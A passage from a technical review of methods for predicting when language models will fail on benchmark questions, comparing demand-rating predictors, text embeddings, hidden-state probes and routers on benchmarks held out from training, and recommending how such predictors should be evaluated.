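In the standard version of the index, a random rater picks every level equally often. With six levels, the variance of random ratings is (6² − 1) / 12, or 2.92. If five people rate a question 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, the variance is 0.3 and the index is 0.90. Researchers generally count 0.7 or more as good agreement.

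Before the consensus step, the five people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the demands. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, with a range from 0.75 to 0.94. (The preprint calls this figure $r_{WG}$ in one place and a Spearman correlation, which measures something different, in another. The supplement uses $r_{WG}$.)

An average index of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks. Ratings one level apart have an index of 0.83, so GPT-4o could be off by one level on four-fifths of the questions and still reach 0.86. Easy agreement also counts in full. For spatial reasoning, GPT-4o and the human raters both rated 29 of the 50 questions 0.

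The check is also limited because the raters were authors. They knew what each rubric was meant to measure and probably shared ways of settling doubtful cases that aren't written in the rubrics. Their agreement is evidence that people who know the rubrics well can apply them consistently. Outsiders would have to rate the same questions without help to test whether the written rubrics are enough.

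Some disagreements between the human raters and GPT-4o are about which kind of knowledge a question needs. One multiple-choice question asks for the results of fertilisation. The human raters gave it 0 for applied sciences, presumably because it is basic biology, while GPT-4o gave it 4 and then answered it correctly.

GPT-4o is also one of the subject models, so it might misrate the same questions it answers incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this. The correlation between GPT-4o's disagreement with people's ratings and its failures averaged −0.06 over the 18 demands. Correlations for individual demands ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but with only 50 questions per demand, much of that spread could be chance.

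In another check, the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again. The index of agreement between the old and new ratings averaged 0.92 and was lowest for everyday knowledge, at 0.74. Shuffling leaves nearly all the wording intact, so this doesn't show whether the ratings would stay similar if the questions were completely rewritten.

### Why a rating should carry over to a new benchmark

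A rating should measure difficulty directly, unlike a topic word such as "triangle". If the 19 ratings covered everything that affects success, a subject model would have the same chance of answering two questions correctly whenever their ratings matched, even if the questions came from different benchmarks.

For example, GPT-4o rates most problems in the easy version of OlymMATH at around 3 for quantitative reasoning, while it rates many more problems in the hard version at 4. A predictor that has learned from other benchmarks how a model's success changes between 3 and 4 can apply that to OlymMATH, even if its training data included no Olympiad problems.

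It also helps that a higher rating nearly always means a lower chance of success, whereas individual numbers in an embedding have no such consistent relationship with success. Zhou and colleagues tested each demand on the questions where no other demand had a higher rating, and found that higher ratings went with lower success for 17 of the 18 demands. For 14 of those, the correlation was stronger than −0.25. Spatial reasoning was the exception, but few questions in the collection require much of it.

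Logistic regression is a useful test of this idea because it can only add up the ratings with fixed weights, so it can't learn that one demand matters only in combination with another. It still transferred almost as well as the random forest for all nine non-reasoning models, with an AUROC on unseen benchmarks within 0.02 of the forest's. For GPT-4o, logistic regression scored 0.814 and the forest 0.826.

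For the reasoning models, by contrast, logistic regression did much worse than the forest. It scored 0.607 for o1, compared with the forest's 0.710, and was also more than 0.07 behind for the DeepSeek models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A weighted sum of the ratings is therefore much worse at capturing what makes questions hard for these models.

### Could a predictor still recognise the benchmark?

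Ratings may also transfer better because they discard a question's names, phrasing and most of its topic. Their 19 coarse numbers therefore contain less information about its source than the hundreds or thousands of numbers in an embedding. But they could still reveal the source, since six levels on 18 scales allow $6^{18}$ combinations, or about 100 trillion, far more than enough to tell 20 benchmarks apart.

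The benchmarks also have considerably different demand profiles, according to Zhou and colleagues. ChemLLMBench, for instance, has high ratings for specialist knowledge, while Date Arithmetic has low ratings on almost every demand. A random forest might identify Date Arithmetic from these low ratings and predict the model's average success rate on that benchmark, as an embedding-based predictor could.

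There appears to be no published test of how well the ratings identify a benchmark, though one would be easy to run. Torti and colleagues' classifier identified sources almost perfectly from embeddings, and researchers could train the same kind of classifier to identify the 20 benchmarks from the 19 ratings. If it were nearly as accurate, that would mean the small number of ratings doesn't prevent the source from being identified.

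Even with that result, the ratings could be useful on new benchmarks. When a question's own benchmark is missing from the training data, the training questions with the closest ratings make similar demands. They should be a better guide to its difficulty than the questions with the closest embeddings, which have similar wording. Recognising the source benchmark would still help explain the high score on familiar benchmarks and some of the fall from 0.838 to 0.747.

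A more informative experiment would replace every question's ratings with the average ratings of its benchmark, so that all questions in a benchmark get the same prediction. If the AUROC on unseen benchmarks stayed near 0.747, the original predictor must do little more than rank whole benchmarks by difficulty. If it dropped a lot, the ratings of individual questions must matter. The distinction matters because the published AUROCs probably pool all the benchmarks.

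### What makes the ratings work?

The supplement to the *Nature* version has many variations on the original predictor. These are the average AUROCs, with random forests in every row except the one for logistic regression:

| Input to the predictor | In-distribution | Task-held-out | Benchmark-held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers, rated by GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader ratings | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
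| Six of the 19 numbers | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All 19, logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| All 19, rated by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| All 19, rated by LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| One general difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| One difficulty rating with a rubric | 0.704 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Bloom's taxonomy and general difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
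| Miller and Tang's task types | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Miller and Tang's task types and general difficulty | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |

Interpretability alone isn't enough to make ratings transfer well. Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals and Miller and Tang's list of six kinds of work, such as summarising and finding information, are both easy to understand but transfer badly. They mainly describe what kind of task a question is, and a task of any kind can be easy or hard. Interpretability probably helps indirectly, because people can define levels of difficulty and check whether the ratings follow them.

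The small number of features doesn't explain the result either, since Bloom's taxonomy supplies only one rating per question and does much worse. Most of the 19 ratings are unnecessary for the average score, which reaches 0.742 with just six: unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues picked these six by their importance in forests trained on all 20 benchmarks, so the choice was partly based on the benchmarks they later withheld. A different collection of benchmarks might need other ratings. The ten most important ratings also differ between subject models. Logical reasoning ranks second for the LLaMA models but isn't in the top ten for the DeepSeek models.

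Researchers could test the effect of the number of features separately by compressing each GloVe average to 19 numbers and training the same forest on them. If the score on unseen benchmarks stayed near 0.480, the demand ratings' advantage wouldn't come from having fewer numbers. Zhou and colleagues' ablations don't include this comparison.

GPT-4o's own judgement seems to account for much of the predictor's performance. On unseen benchmarks, a single GPT-4o rating of general difficulty achieves about four-fifths of the full predictor's advantage over chance. Adding a rubric for general difficulty lowered the single rating's AUROC from 0.699 to 0.660, so detailed instructions don't automatically improve a rating. The full set of ratings is still better, especially in calibration, where its error is 0.038 compared with 0.090 for the single rating.

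DeepSeek-V3's ratings work almost as well as GPT-4o's, so the advantage doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the rater. This holds even when GPT-4o is the subject model, where DeepSeek-V3's ratings give an AUROC of 0.802 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.826 for GPT-4o's own. GPT-4o's ratings therefore don't benefit much from any special ability to predict its own failures.

The comparison with LLaMA-3.1-8B comes closest to separating the effect of using ratings from the effect of the rater's knowledge. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model of this size to predict success from the text, it had an AUROC of 0.840 on familiar benchmarks and 0.692 on unseen ones. When they used its instruction-trained version to rate the questions, a forest trained on those ratings scored 0.803 and 0.714. The ratings discard information that helps on familiar benchmarks, but the forest's AUROC falls less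 on unseen ones, and its calibration error there is 0.042, compared with 0.121 for the fine-tuned model.

So ratings seem to help even when the rater isn't very capable, and a better rater helps more. But the gap between 0.692 and 0.714 is small, and for o1 the fine-tuned model scores 0.704, higher than the 0.676 from the small model's ratings. The evidence for better calibration is much stronger than the evidence for better ranking.

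GPT-4o may also have seen some of the exam questions before, along with remarks about how hard they are. That would give it an advantage that wouldn't carry over to private data. Testing on newly written questions would rule this out.

### Why the score still falls to 0.747

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to combinations of demands that are missing from the training benchmarks and to a shortage of very hard questions. Both explanations are reasonable, and they lead to different predictions.

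If missing combinations are the problem, errors should be largest for questions whose ratings are far from those of any training question. Researchers can check this with the existing data. They could then test whether adding training questions that fill the gaps helps more than adding the same number of ordinary questions. If the explanation is right, only the questions that fill the gaps should help much.

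The collection has gaps to fill. Abstraction is strongly correlated with several other demands, so questions that need a lot of abstraction but little logical reasoning are rare. Many other questions are nearly redundant. Zhou and colleagues made a smaller version of their collection by comparing each question's ratings with those of its ten closest neighbours and randomly removing 90% of the questions with very similar neighbours. This left 6,179 of the 16,108 questions.

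More results on the same questions don't seem to help. The researchers trained a single forest on results from all 15 subject models, which gave it 15 times as many examples, and included the model's name in each example. Its AUROC on unseen benchmarks was 0.735, slightly below the original. This fits the idea that the training data lacks certain kinds of questions, but it isn't strong evidence, because the forest's only information about each model was its name.

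The shortage of hard questions is less convincing as a general explanation. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fails 44% of the questions, so the predictor has plenty of failures to learn from. Yet the predictor's AUROC on unseen benchmarks falls almost as much for this model as for o1. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is about as accurate as GPT-4o, but AUROC falls by 0.137 for the DeepSeek model and only 0.056 for GPT-4o. Something about reasoning models other than their success rate must matter. Their long chains of thought may change which combinations of demands are hard, which would also explain why logistic regression predicts their performance so badly.

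To test this explanation fairly, researchers would add very hard questions to the training data but keep the test questions the same. Adding them to the test would widen the range of difficulty, which can raise AUROC even if the predictor hasn't improved. Researchers would also need finer ratings at the top of the scale, since a rating of 5 currently covers everything from very hard upwards. Zhou and colleagues propose a separate rubric, with levels from 5 to 10 or more, for questions with the highest rating on the current scale.

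Another possible cause is that the rubrics don't cover every demand. For example, two questions might have the same 19 ratings even though only one has a trap in its wording. If this matters, predictions will be wrong on some new benchmarks even for questions whose ratings closely match the training data. Filling gaps in the training data wouldn't fix those errors or restore whatever part of the 0.838 comes from recognising familiar benchmarks.

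Errors in the ratings, errors in the grading of answers, and randomness in the subject models also limit the predictor. They affect familiar benchmarks too, so they help explain why even the in-distribution AUROC is well below 1. They explain the fall in AUROC on withheld benchmarks only if they are worse on some of those benchmarks.

### What the ratings cost

Rating the questions costs much more than training the forest. Each question needs 18 ratings, and for each rating the rater processes the question and a rubric with 18 examples. If each rating averages 2,500 tokens (word fragments), one question takes 45,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $2.50 per million tokens, that is about 11 cents per question, or $1,800 for all 16,108. The real cost depends on the length of the rubrics, the price of the model and whether the provider charges less for repeated text.

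Researchers pay to rate the training questions only once, because the same ratings work for every subject model, but a predictor in use also needs ratings for every new question. For a router, rating a question at 11 cents would cost over 50 times as much as an answer priced at a fifth of a cent, so running several models and comparing their answers would be cheaper. Using only the six best numbers, which require five rubrics and the unguessability score, would cut the rating cost by about 70%. An eight-billion-parameter rater would be cheaper still, though less accurate. To forecast a model's accuracy on a new benchmark, an operator can rate a random sample of a few hundred questions, for around $30 at the full price.

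## Do richer text representations close the gap?

Richer representations close part of the gap, but a newer text embedding alone isn't enough. In one set of tests on unseen kinds of question, embeddings from a strong encoder often did worse than simple averages of word vectors. Hidden states, the numbers a language model computes at a given layer as it processes a text, have transferred better. But a predictor trained on hidden states from trivia questions does little better than chance on arithmetic word problems.

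### Is GloVe too weak a comparison?

An average of GloVe vectors ignores word order, and few people would choose it today to represent a difficult exam question. Zhou and colleagues may therefore have compared their demand-based predictor with a weak baseline. If so, the difference between their predictor's 0.747 and the GloVe predictor's 0.480 on unseen benchmarks reflects the limits of GloVe more than those of text embeddings in general.

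The fine-tuned LLaMA model partly answers this objection, because it processes the words in order and still scored only 0.692 on the same benchmarks, below the demand-based predictor. But it closes about four-fifths of the gap between GloVe and that predictor. Most of the gap therefore comes from information in the text that GloVe averages leave out, and only a small part comes from an advantage of ratings over text.

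A fine-tuned language model isn't a good substitute for a modern embedding, though. Fine-tuning can teach the model something about difficulty, but it can also overfit it to the training benchmarks. A fixed sentence encoder avoids this overfitting but learns nothing from the subject model's results, so it could score higher or lower than 0.692.

Zhou and colleagues' three main predictors don't include a fixed modern encoder, and the main studies of modern encoders and hidden states don't include demand ratings. Researchers could easily compare demand ratings with a modern encoder directly by embedding the same 16,108 questions with a recent encoder, training a predictor for each subject model, and withholding the same 20 benchmarks. They should try logistic regression as well as a random forest, because a forest splits on one number at a time and an embedding usually spreads its information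 over many. Using only a forest could therefore understate the encoder's performance.

### A stronger encoder on withheld datasets

*100 instances is all you need* provides earlier evidence on stronger encoders, although it mainly aimed to predict how a new language model would do on a question after running it on only 100 others. It trained one predictor on the results of many older models, with a representation of the question and each model's record on the 100 reference questions as inputs. For comparison, it also trained a separate predictor for each new model on that model's results on all the training questions.

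They used two collections. KindsOfReasoning has 37,529 questions from 22 datasets and results for 14 OpenAI models, including four versions of GPT-4 that they treated as new. The part of HELM-Lite they used has 4,285 questions and results for 30 models, including eight Claude and Llama models that they treated as new.

The study compared four representations. The strongest was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the encoder that *PredictaBoard* later used. Two others, Word2Vec and FastText, were averages of word vectors, as with GloVe, and the fourth was based on word frequencies. The study tested each one with logistic regression and with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

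Besides a random split of each collection, they set up seven tests that withheld a whole group of datasets from training:

| Collection | Withheld group | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| KindsOfReasoning | Arithmetic | 14,943 |
| KindsOfReasoning | Causal reasoning | 11,648 |
| KindsOfReasoning | Logical, spatial, analogical and similar reasoning | 10,938 |
| KindsOfReasoning | World knowledge and common sense | 8,481 |
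| HELM-Lite | Mathematics | 1,312 |
| HELM-Lite | Law | 1,557 |
| HELM-Lite | Common sense, medicine and other exam subjects | 1,416 |

These tests are generally harder than withholding one benchmark at a time, because they usually remove both a dataset and those most similar to it from the training data.

OpenAI's embeddings usually gave the best predictions on the random splits, but they often did worse than simpler ones such as Word2Vec on the withheld groups. AUROCs were generally lower on the withheld groups for every representation. The study presents these results only in charts, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

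A stronger encoder can therefore help on familiar datasets and hurt on new ones, possibly because a richer embedding gives the classifier more detail to recognise the training datasets by. Other results in the study suggest overfitting. On KindsOfReasoning, cutting the training set from around 20,000 questions to 3,000 made little difference in most tests. On some withheld groups, predictors that learned from a new model's results on 100 questions beat those that learned from its results on the whole training set. The researchers also chose each classifier by its score on familiar datasets, which may have favoured the ones that fitted those datasets most closely.

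In the arithmetic test, at least one predictor had an AUROC below 0.4. The shifting training average that may affect Zhou and colleagues' scores can't explain this score, because the researchers trained the predictor once and then applied it to the whole withheld group. It must have learned something from the other datasets that was wrong for arithmetic. However, it also learned from older models and then predicted for GPT-4, so the change of model may have contributed.

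The study suggests that language models may be inherently hard to predict on new kinds of question, but also that more informative features might help. Later results with demand ratings favour the second explanation. Zhou and colleagues' predictor reached 0.826 for GPT-4o on unseen benchmarks, so at least one model of that generation was fairly predictable there. The two studies use different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

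### Hidden states of the subject model

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) replaced the general-purpose encoder with the subject model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. The researchers recorded this list at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, and tested whether it could predict if the answer would be correct.

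Unlike the other predictors, this one requires the subject model to process the question first. That usually takes far less computation than writing a long answer, but the predictor also requires access to the model's internal activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-4o.

The researchers used a very simple linear probe, a classifier that depends on a single direction in the space of hidden states. They averaged the hidden states of all training questions that the model answered correctly, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and of all those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The probe's direction is the difference between the averages, and its score for a new hidden state $h$ is how far $h$ lies along that direction from the midpoint $\mu$:

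$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 3) for successes and (1, −1) for failures. Then $w$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with hidden state (3.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so its score is (3 + 4) / 5, or 1.4. A positive score means the hidden state is closer to the average success than to the average failure. The score isn't a probability, so the study reports AUROC but no calibration error.

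The training data came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions on many subjects. The researchers used 10,000 of its questions to choose a layer for each subject model, usually one between the middle and the end of the stack, and about 50,000 others for training and in-distribution testing. They then applied the same probe to five other datasets:

- **Cities** asks which country a city is in.
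- **Notable People** asks for a person's year of birth.
- **Medals** asks which country won gold in a particular Olympic event.
- **Math operations** contains short sums such as 5 plus 2.
- **GSM8K** contains school arithmetic problems in words, most of which take several steps.

All the questions require a written answer, so a model can't get many right by guessing. The six subject models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and include versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

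The main comparison was a predictor that used logistic regression on 3,072-number embeddings from text-embedding-3-large, also trained on TriviaQA. The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the plain average AUROC over the six models:

| Test dataset | OpenAI embeddings | Stated confidence | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-distribution) | 0.807 | 0.572 | 0.776 |
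| Cities | 0.683 | 0.631 | 0.842 |
| Notable People | 0.657 | 0.577 | 0.749 |
| Medals | 0.613 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Math operations | 0.444 | 0.612 | 0.834 |
| GSM8K | 0.575 | 0.543 | 0.557 |

The embeddings did better than the probe for five of the six models on TriviaQA, but the probe did better for all six on Cities, Notable People and Math operations. Results on Medals were closer, and the embeddings were ahead for Qwen 2.5 7B, by 0.622 to 0.586. Stated confidence usually predicted poorly. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B on Math operations, where it scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

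Each of these AUROCs covers a single dataset, so recognising the dataset doesn't raise the score. This makes the test more demanding in one respect than the test of demand ratings on held-out benchmarks, which probably pools 20 benchmarks. The probe's 0.842 on Cities therefore isn't evidence that hidden states work better than demand ratings.

On Math operations, the embeddings' AUROC was below 0.5, the level of chance, for five of the six models, and only 0.337 for a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that weak signals can push scores slightly below 0.5, but 0.337 is far lower. Neither rotating benchmarks nor comparing datasets could have caused it, because the predictor learned from one dataset and the score covers only one other. Reversing the predictor's ranking would give 0.663, so the embeddings contain information about which sums this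 model gets wrong, but the weights learned from trivia questions apply it in reverse.

This is clearer evidence of a reversed association than Zhou and colleagues' averages, and it shows that the problem isn't limited to old word vectors. Their GloVe predictor used a different representation and different questions, so the association may not have reversed there.

### Where the probe fails

On GSM8K, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601, and the embedding-based predictor scored slightly higher for four of the six models. On the other datasets, the probe usually needed only about 2,560 trivia questions for training to match its full performance, but on GSM8K it stayed near chance no matter how many it was trained on.

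Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on other GSM8K questions, so the hidden states do contain information about success on that benchmark. The direction learned from trivia is the wrong one for predicting it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that correctness on facts and in mathematical reasoning may correspond to different directions inside a model.

However, the 0.834 on short sums doesn't fit a simple division between facts and numbers. The number of steps may matter more. After processing a GSM8K problem, a model still has to write out most of the calculation, and it can make an error at any step. A hidden state from before the first step may contain little information about those errors.

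Individual examples suggest that the trivia direction may mainly reflect how familiar a question's subject is to the model. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers on Notable People, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of its highest-scoring errors put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" tended to score lowest. Familiarity should help predict success on many kinds of factual question, but much less on word problems about invented people.

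Predictors that use hidden states can also learn features specific to one dataset. Some probes trained on the smaller datasets transferred well and others didn't, and most of their directions were nearly at right angles to one another. The TriviaQA probe transferred best overall, probably because that dataset's questions are so varied.

The comparison with OpenAI's embeddings also changes both the representation and the classifier. A difference between two averages is much less prone to overfitting than logistic regression, which sets a separate weight for each of 3,072 numbers to fit the training results as well as possible. Applying the difference of averages to OpenAI's embeddings would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from its simplicity.

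Another useful check would be to train a probe on one model's hidden states to predict a different model's success. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that a model's hidden states contain information about its own abilities. If Llama's hidden states predicted Mistral's success as well as Mistral's own did, the probe would be measuring something more general, such as how obscure a question is.

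### Hidden states in routing

Torti and colleagues routed prompts using hidden states from a model that wasn't one of the candidates for answering them. They ran each prompt through the first 21 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept the 3,584 numbers for the last token. Qwen's hidden states can't contain the candidates' own signals about whether they will succeed, so any benefit must come from general information about the prompt.

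Better routing doesn't necessarily mean better predictions of success. Suppose two models cost the same. On an easy question, the large model has a 0.95 chance of success and the small one 0.90. On a hard question, their chances are 0.30 and 0.10. A bad predictor gives the large and small models 0.5 and 0.4 on the easy question, and 0.8 and 0.7 on the hard one. A router using these predictions correctly picks the large model both times, even though the predictor ranks the two questions backwards for both models. That mistake would lower AUROC but not routing utility. Utility also depends on predicted costs, which AUROC ignores.

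The experiment replaced the GTE embeddings with the layer-21 hidden states and left the routing rules unchanged. The two encoders are about the same size and both come from the Qwen family. The main difference is their training, since GTE's developers adapted it for text similarity and search, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to respond to instructions. The table gives the average utility over the 13 cost penalties on sources absent from training:

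| Routing rule | RouterBench, GTE | RouterBench, hidden states | SPROUT, GTE | SPROUT, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Family Adaptation | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |
| Ridge regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
| Small neural network | 0.6755 | 0.6918 | 0.7564 | 0.7667 |
| Avengers-Pro | 0.6662 | 0.6581 | 0.7439 | 0.7714 |

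On unseen sources, the nearest-neighbour router clearly beats the best single model when it uses hidden states, but not when it uses GTE embeddings. The best single model scores 0.6618 on RouterBench and 0.7575 on SPROUT. On familiar RouterBench sources, switching from GTE to hidden states raises the router's utility only from 0.7282 to 0.7352, less than a fifth of the gain on unseen ones.

The SPROUT result is the more convincing of the two because the researchers chose layer 21 after exploratory work on RouterBench, and that layer may suit RouterBench particularly well. They report, however, that the results hold across layers. They also tested only one pair of encoders. As with GTE, no router using hidden states beats the best single model on unseen sources when cost doesn't matter.

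### Why the hidden states helped

Hidden states group prompts by answer format much more reliably than GTE embeddings do. With a prompt's own source removed, 99.9% of its hidden-state neighbours on RouterBench and 90.2% on SPROUT share its format, compared with 76.4% and 58.9% for GTE.

Restricting GTE's neighbours to prompts in the same format, which also changes their sources, achieves 92% of the hidden states' improvement on RouterBench but only 27% on SPROUT. Torti and colleagues haven't identified what accounts for the rest of the improvement.

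The neighbours don't come from a wider range of sources either. On SPROUT, a single source supplies 92.0% of a prompt's neighbours on average, up from 84.1% with GTE. On RouterBench, the share falls slightly, from 78.4% to 72.7%. The nearest-neighbour router still relies mostly on one source, but often a different one than with GTE, and that source's results are apparently a better guide.

A second experiment separated predictions of success from predictions of cost by taking one from GTE's neighbours and the other from the hidden states' neighbours:

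| Estimates of success | Estimates of cost | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | GTE | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Hidden states | GTE | 0.6754 | 0.7709 |
| GTE | Hidden states | 0.6965 | 0.7560 |
| Hidden states | Hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

On RouterBench, changing only the cost estimates produces 89% of the full gain, so the improvement mostly reflects better estimates of each answer's cost, which have little to do with whether the answer will be correct. On SPROUT, however, changing only the success estimates produces 89% of the gain.

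The errors in the success estimates are more relevant to predicting performance. Their mean squared error on unseen sources fell by 13.6% on RouterBench and 22.2% on SPROUT. This is encouraging, but the error could have fallen either because the predictor ranked questions better or merely because its estimates moved closer to the model's overall success rate on each new source. Suppose a model answers 30% of a new source's questions correctly. A predictor that outputs 0.4 for every question has a mean squared error of 0.22, while one that outputs 0.8 has an error of 0.46, yet both have an AUROC of 0.5. A separate AUROC for each withheld source would show whether hidden states help identify the questions a model will fail.

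### Better routing with the same embedding

Family Adaptation, the method that uses a classifier's source probabilities as weights, improves routing on unseen sources without changing the embedding. Torti and colleagues call each source a family $f$ and estimate the utility of model $m$ on prompt $x$ as

$$\hat{u}_{\lambda}(x, m) = \sum_{f} p(f \mid x)\,\bigl(\bar{r}_{fm} - \lambda\,\bar{c}_{fm}\bigr)$$

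Here $p(f \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for family $f$, $\bar{r}_{fm}$ and $\bar{c}_{fm}$ are the model's average reward and average dollar cost on that family, and $\lambda$ is the cost penalty.

For example, suppose the classifier gives a new prompt a 0.7 probability of belonging to an arithmetic family and 0.3 of belonging to a programming family. The averages for two candidate models are:

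| Model | Reward, arithmetic | Cost, arithmetic | Reward, programming | Cost, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.9 | $0.01 | 0.7 | $0.02 |
| Small | 0.6 | $0.001 | 0.4 | $0.001 |

At a penalty of 10, the large model's estimate is 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.71 and the small model's is 0.53, so the router picks the large model. At a penalty of 50, the large model's estimate falls to 0.19 and the small model's to 0.49, so the router picks the small model.

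With GTE embeddings, Family Adaptation scores 0.7006 on RouterBench, almost the same as the nearest-neighbour router scores with hidden states. Much of the embedding's apparent weakness on RouterBench therefore came from the nearest-neighbour rule. On SPROUT, changing the rule achieves only about a third of the gain from replacing the embeddings with hidden states. On each collection, combining the two changes gives better results than either alone.

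A more elaborate method doesn't consistently do better. Torti and colleagues also adapted SharedTrunkNet, an existing router that trains several neural networks on hidden states, and gave it the same Qwen model. On unseen sources, SharedTrunkNet scored lower than Family Adaptation with hidden states on RouterBench (0.6949 vs. 0.7157) and slightly higher on SPROUT (0.7829 vs. 0.7767).

Family Adaptation is still a form of source recognition. On familiar RouterBench sources, it scores 0.7211 with GTE, while looking up the best model for each source scores 0.7212. With $\lambda$ set to 0, its formula predicts a model's success using only a weighted average of the model's base rates on the training sources, so two prompts with the same source probabilities get the same prediction, even if one is far harder. The method may well help an operator choose between models on a new benchmark, but that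 doesn't make it good at predicting which questions a given model will fail.

### When a weaker encoder is good enough

In their January 2026 comparison of routers, Li and colleagues got about the same accuracy with GTE as with two weaker encoders. One was nli-bert-base, which its distributors no longer recommend, and the other was a version of MiniLM about 300 times smaller than GTE.

This doesn't contradict the gains from hidden states. Li and colleagues split the data randomly into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and repeated the split with five seeds. They don't describe withholding any datasets, so the training and test sets almost certainly contained questions from the same datasets, which makes this an in-distribution test. Even a weak encoder can recognise familiar datasets. Switching from GTE to hidden states also made little difference on familiar RouterBench sources.

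The three encoders in Li and colleagues' test all produce embeddings meant to reflect a text's meaning, so a stronger one mainly offers a better version of the same information. The hidden states, by contrast, come from a model trained to write answers, and may contain information that such embeddings leave out.

Li and colleagues have released every model's result on every question, so researchers could repeat the encoder comparison with whole datasets withheld. If GTE did clearly better than MiniLM, a stronger embedding would be worth using for new datasets, even though it adds little on familiar ones. If the two still scored about the same, improving this kind of embedding would probably do little for routing on new datasets, and hidden states would be more promising.

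## How should a predictor be tested before it is used on a new benchmark?

Before relying on a predictor for a new benchmark, an operator should test it on whole benchmarks that were not used to develop it, look at its score on each one, and check that it beats much simpler programs. The operator should then label some questions from the new benchmark, because even good scores on those other benchmarks may not carry over to it. Some of these steps have direct evidence, and others are recommendations. No published work appears to test the whole procedure.

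### Hold out whole benchmarks

The first step is to withhold each available benchmark from training in turn and test the predictor on it. Withholding only tasks isn't enough, since Zhou and colleagues' GloVe predictor fell to chance only when whole benchmarks were withheld.

When a benchmark is held out for testing, closely related benchmarks should be removed from the training data too. Otherwise the test can be easy, as it was in *Beyond Scores* (2026). That paper estimates the abilities of 41 models from their results on one benchmark and uses them to predict results on another. Average AUROCs for six such pairs of benchmarks were between 0.77 and 0.86, but the pairs apparently come from just three sets of mathematics questions. The result is useful if the next benchmark is also mathematics, but it is weak evidence of how the method would do on law.

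An operator should also use withheld benchmarks to choose the predictor's settings, and keep different ones for the final test. With 20 benchmarks, for example, an operator could set four aside for the final test and choose the settings by withholding each of the other 16 in turn. *PredictaBoard* provides some evidence for this recommendation, since the best predictors on familiar questions were not the best on an unseen benchmark.

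### Report a score for each benchmark

A predictor can raise its pooled AUROC by ranking whole benchmarks by difficulty, so *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* instead recommends a separate AUROC for each benchmark, along with the average.

A predictor's average score across datasets can still hide a failure on one of them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' embedding-based predictor had an average AUROC of 0.594 on the five datasets it wasn't trained on. That seems weak but usable, yet the predictor did worse than guessing on the short sums.

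The pooled score is still worth reporting, because an operator whose questions come from many sources needs to know which sources are hard. But if the test withholds each benchmark in turn, the training average changes each time, which can distort the pooled score. It is better to train one predictor once and calculate the pooled score from its results on several withheld benchmarks.

### Compare with simple baselines

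A baseline is a simple program that shows how high a score is possible without the predictor's more elaborate input.

| Baseline | What it uses | What it means to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The subject model's average success rate in the training data | The predictor has learned something about the questions |
| Source identity | The benchmark each question comes from | It does more than recognise sources |
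| Length and format | Word count, number of options, multiple-choice or free-form | It does more than use these surface features |
| Best single model (for routers) | Each model's average result in the training data | Switching between models is worthwhile |

Source identity can be a strong baseline. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.826 for a predictor that used only task metadata and 0.568 for one that used only the model's name.

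The source's name doesn't help predict performance on an unseen benchmark, so the baseline can instead be Torti and colleagues' Family Adaptation with the cost penalty set to 0. If an embedding-based predictor can't beat this baseline, it probably isn't using much beyond resemblance to old sources.

There is less evidence on length and format alone, but a related experiment shows why a combined baseline is useful. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tried to detect errors after a model had answered. They measured how much hidden states added to a baseline that combined the answer's identity, length, format and text with the prompt and signals such as token probabilities.

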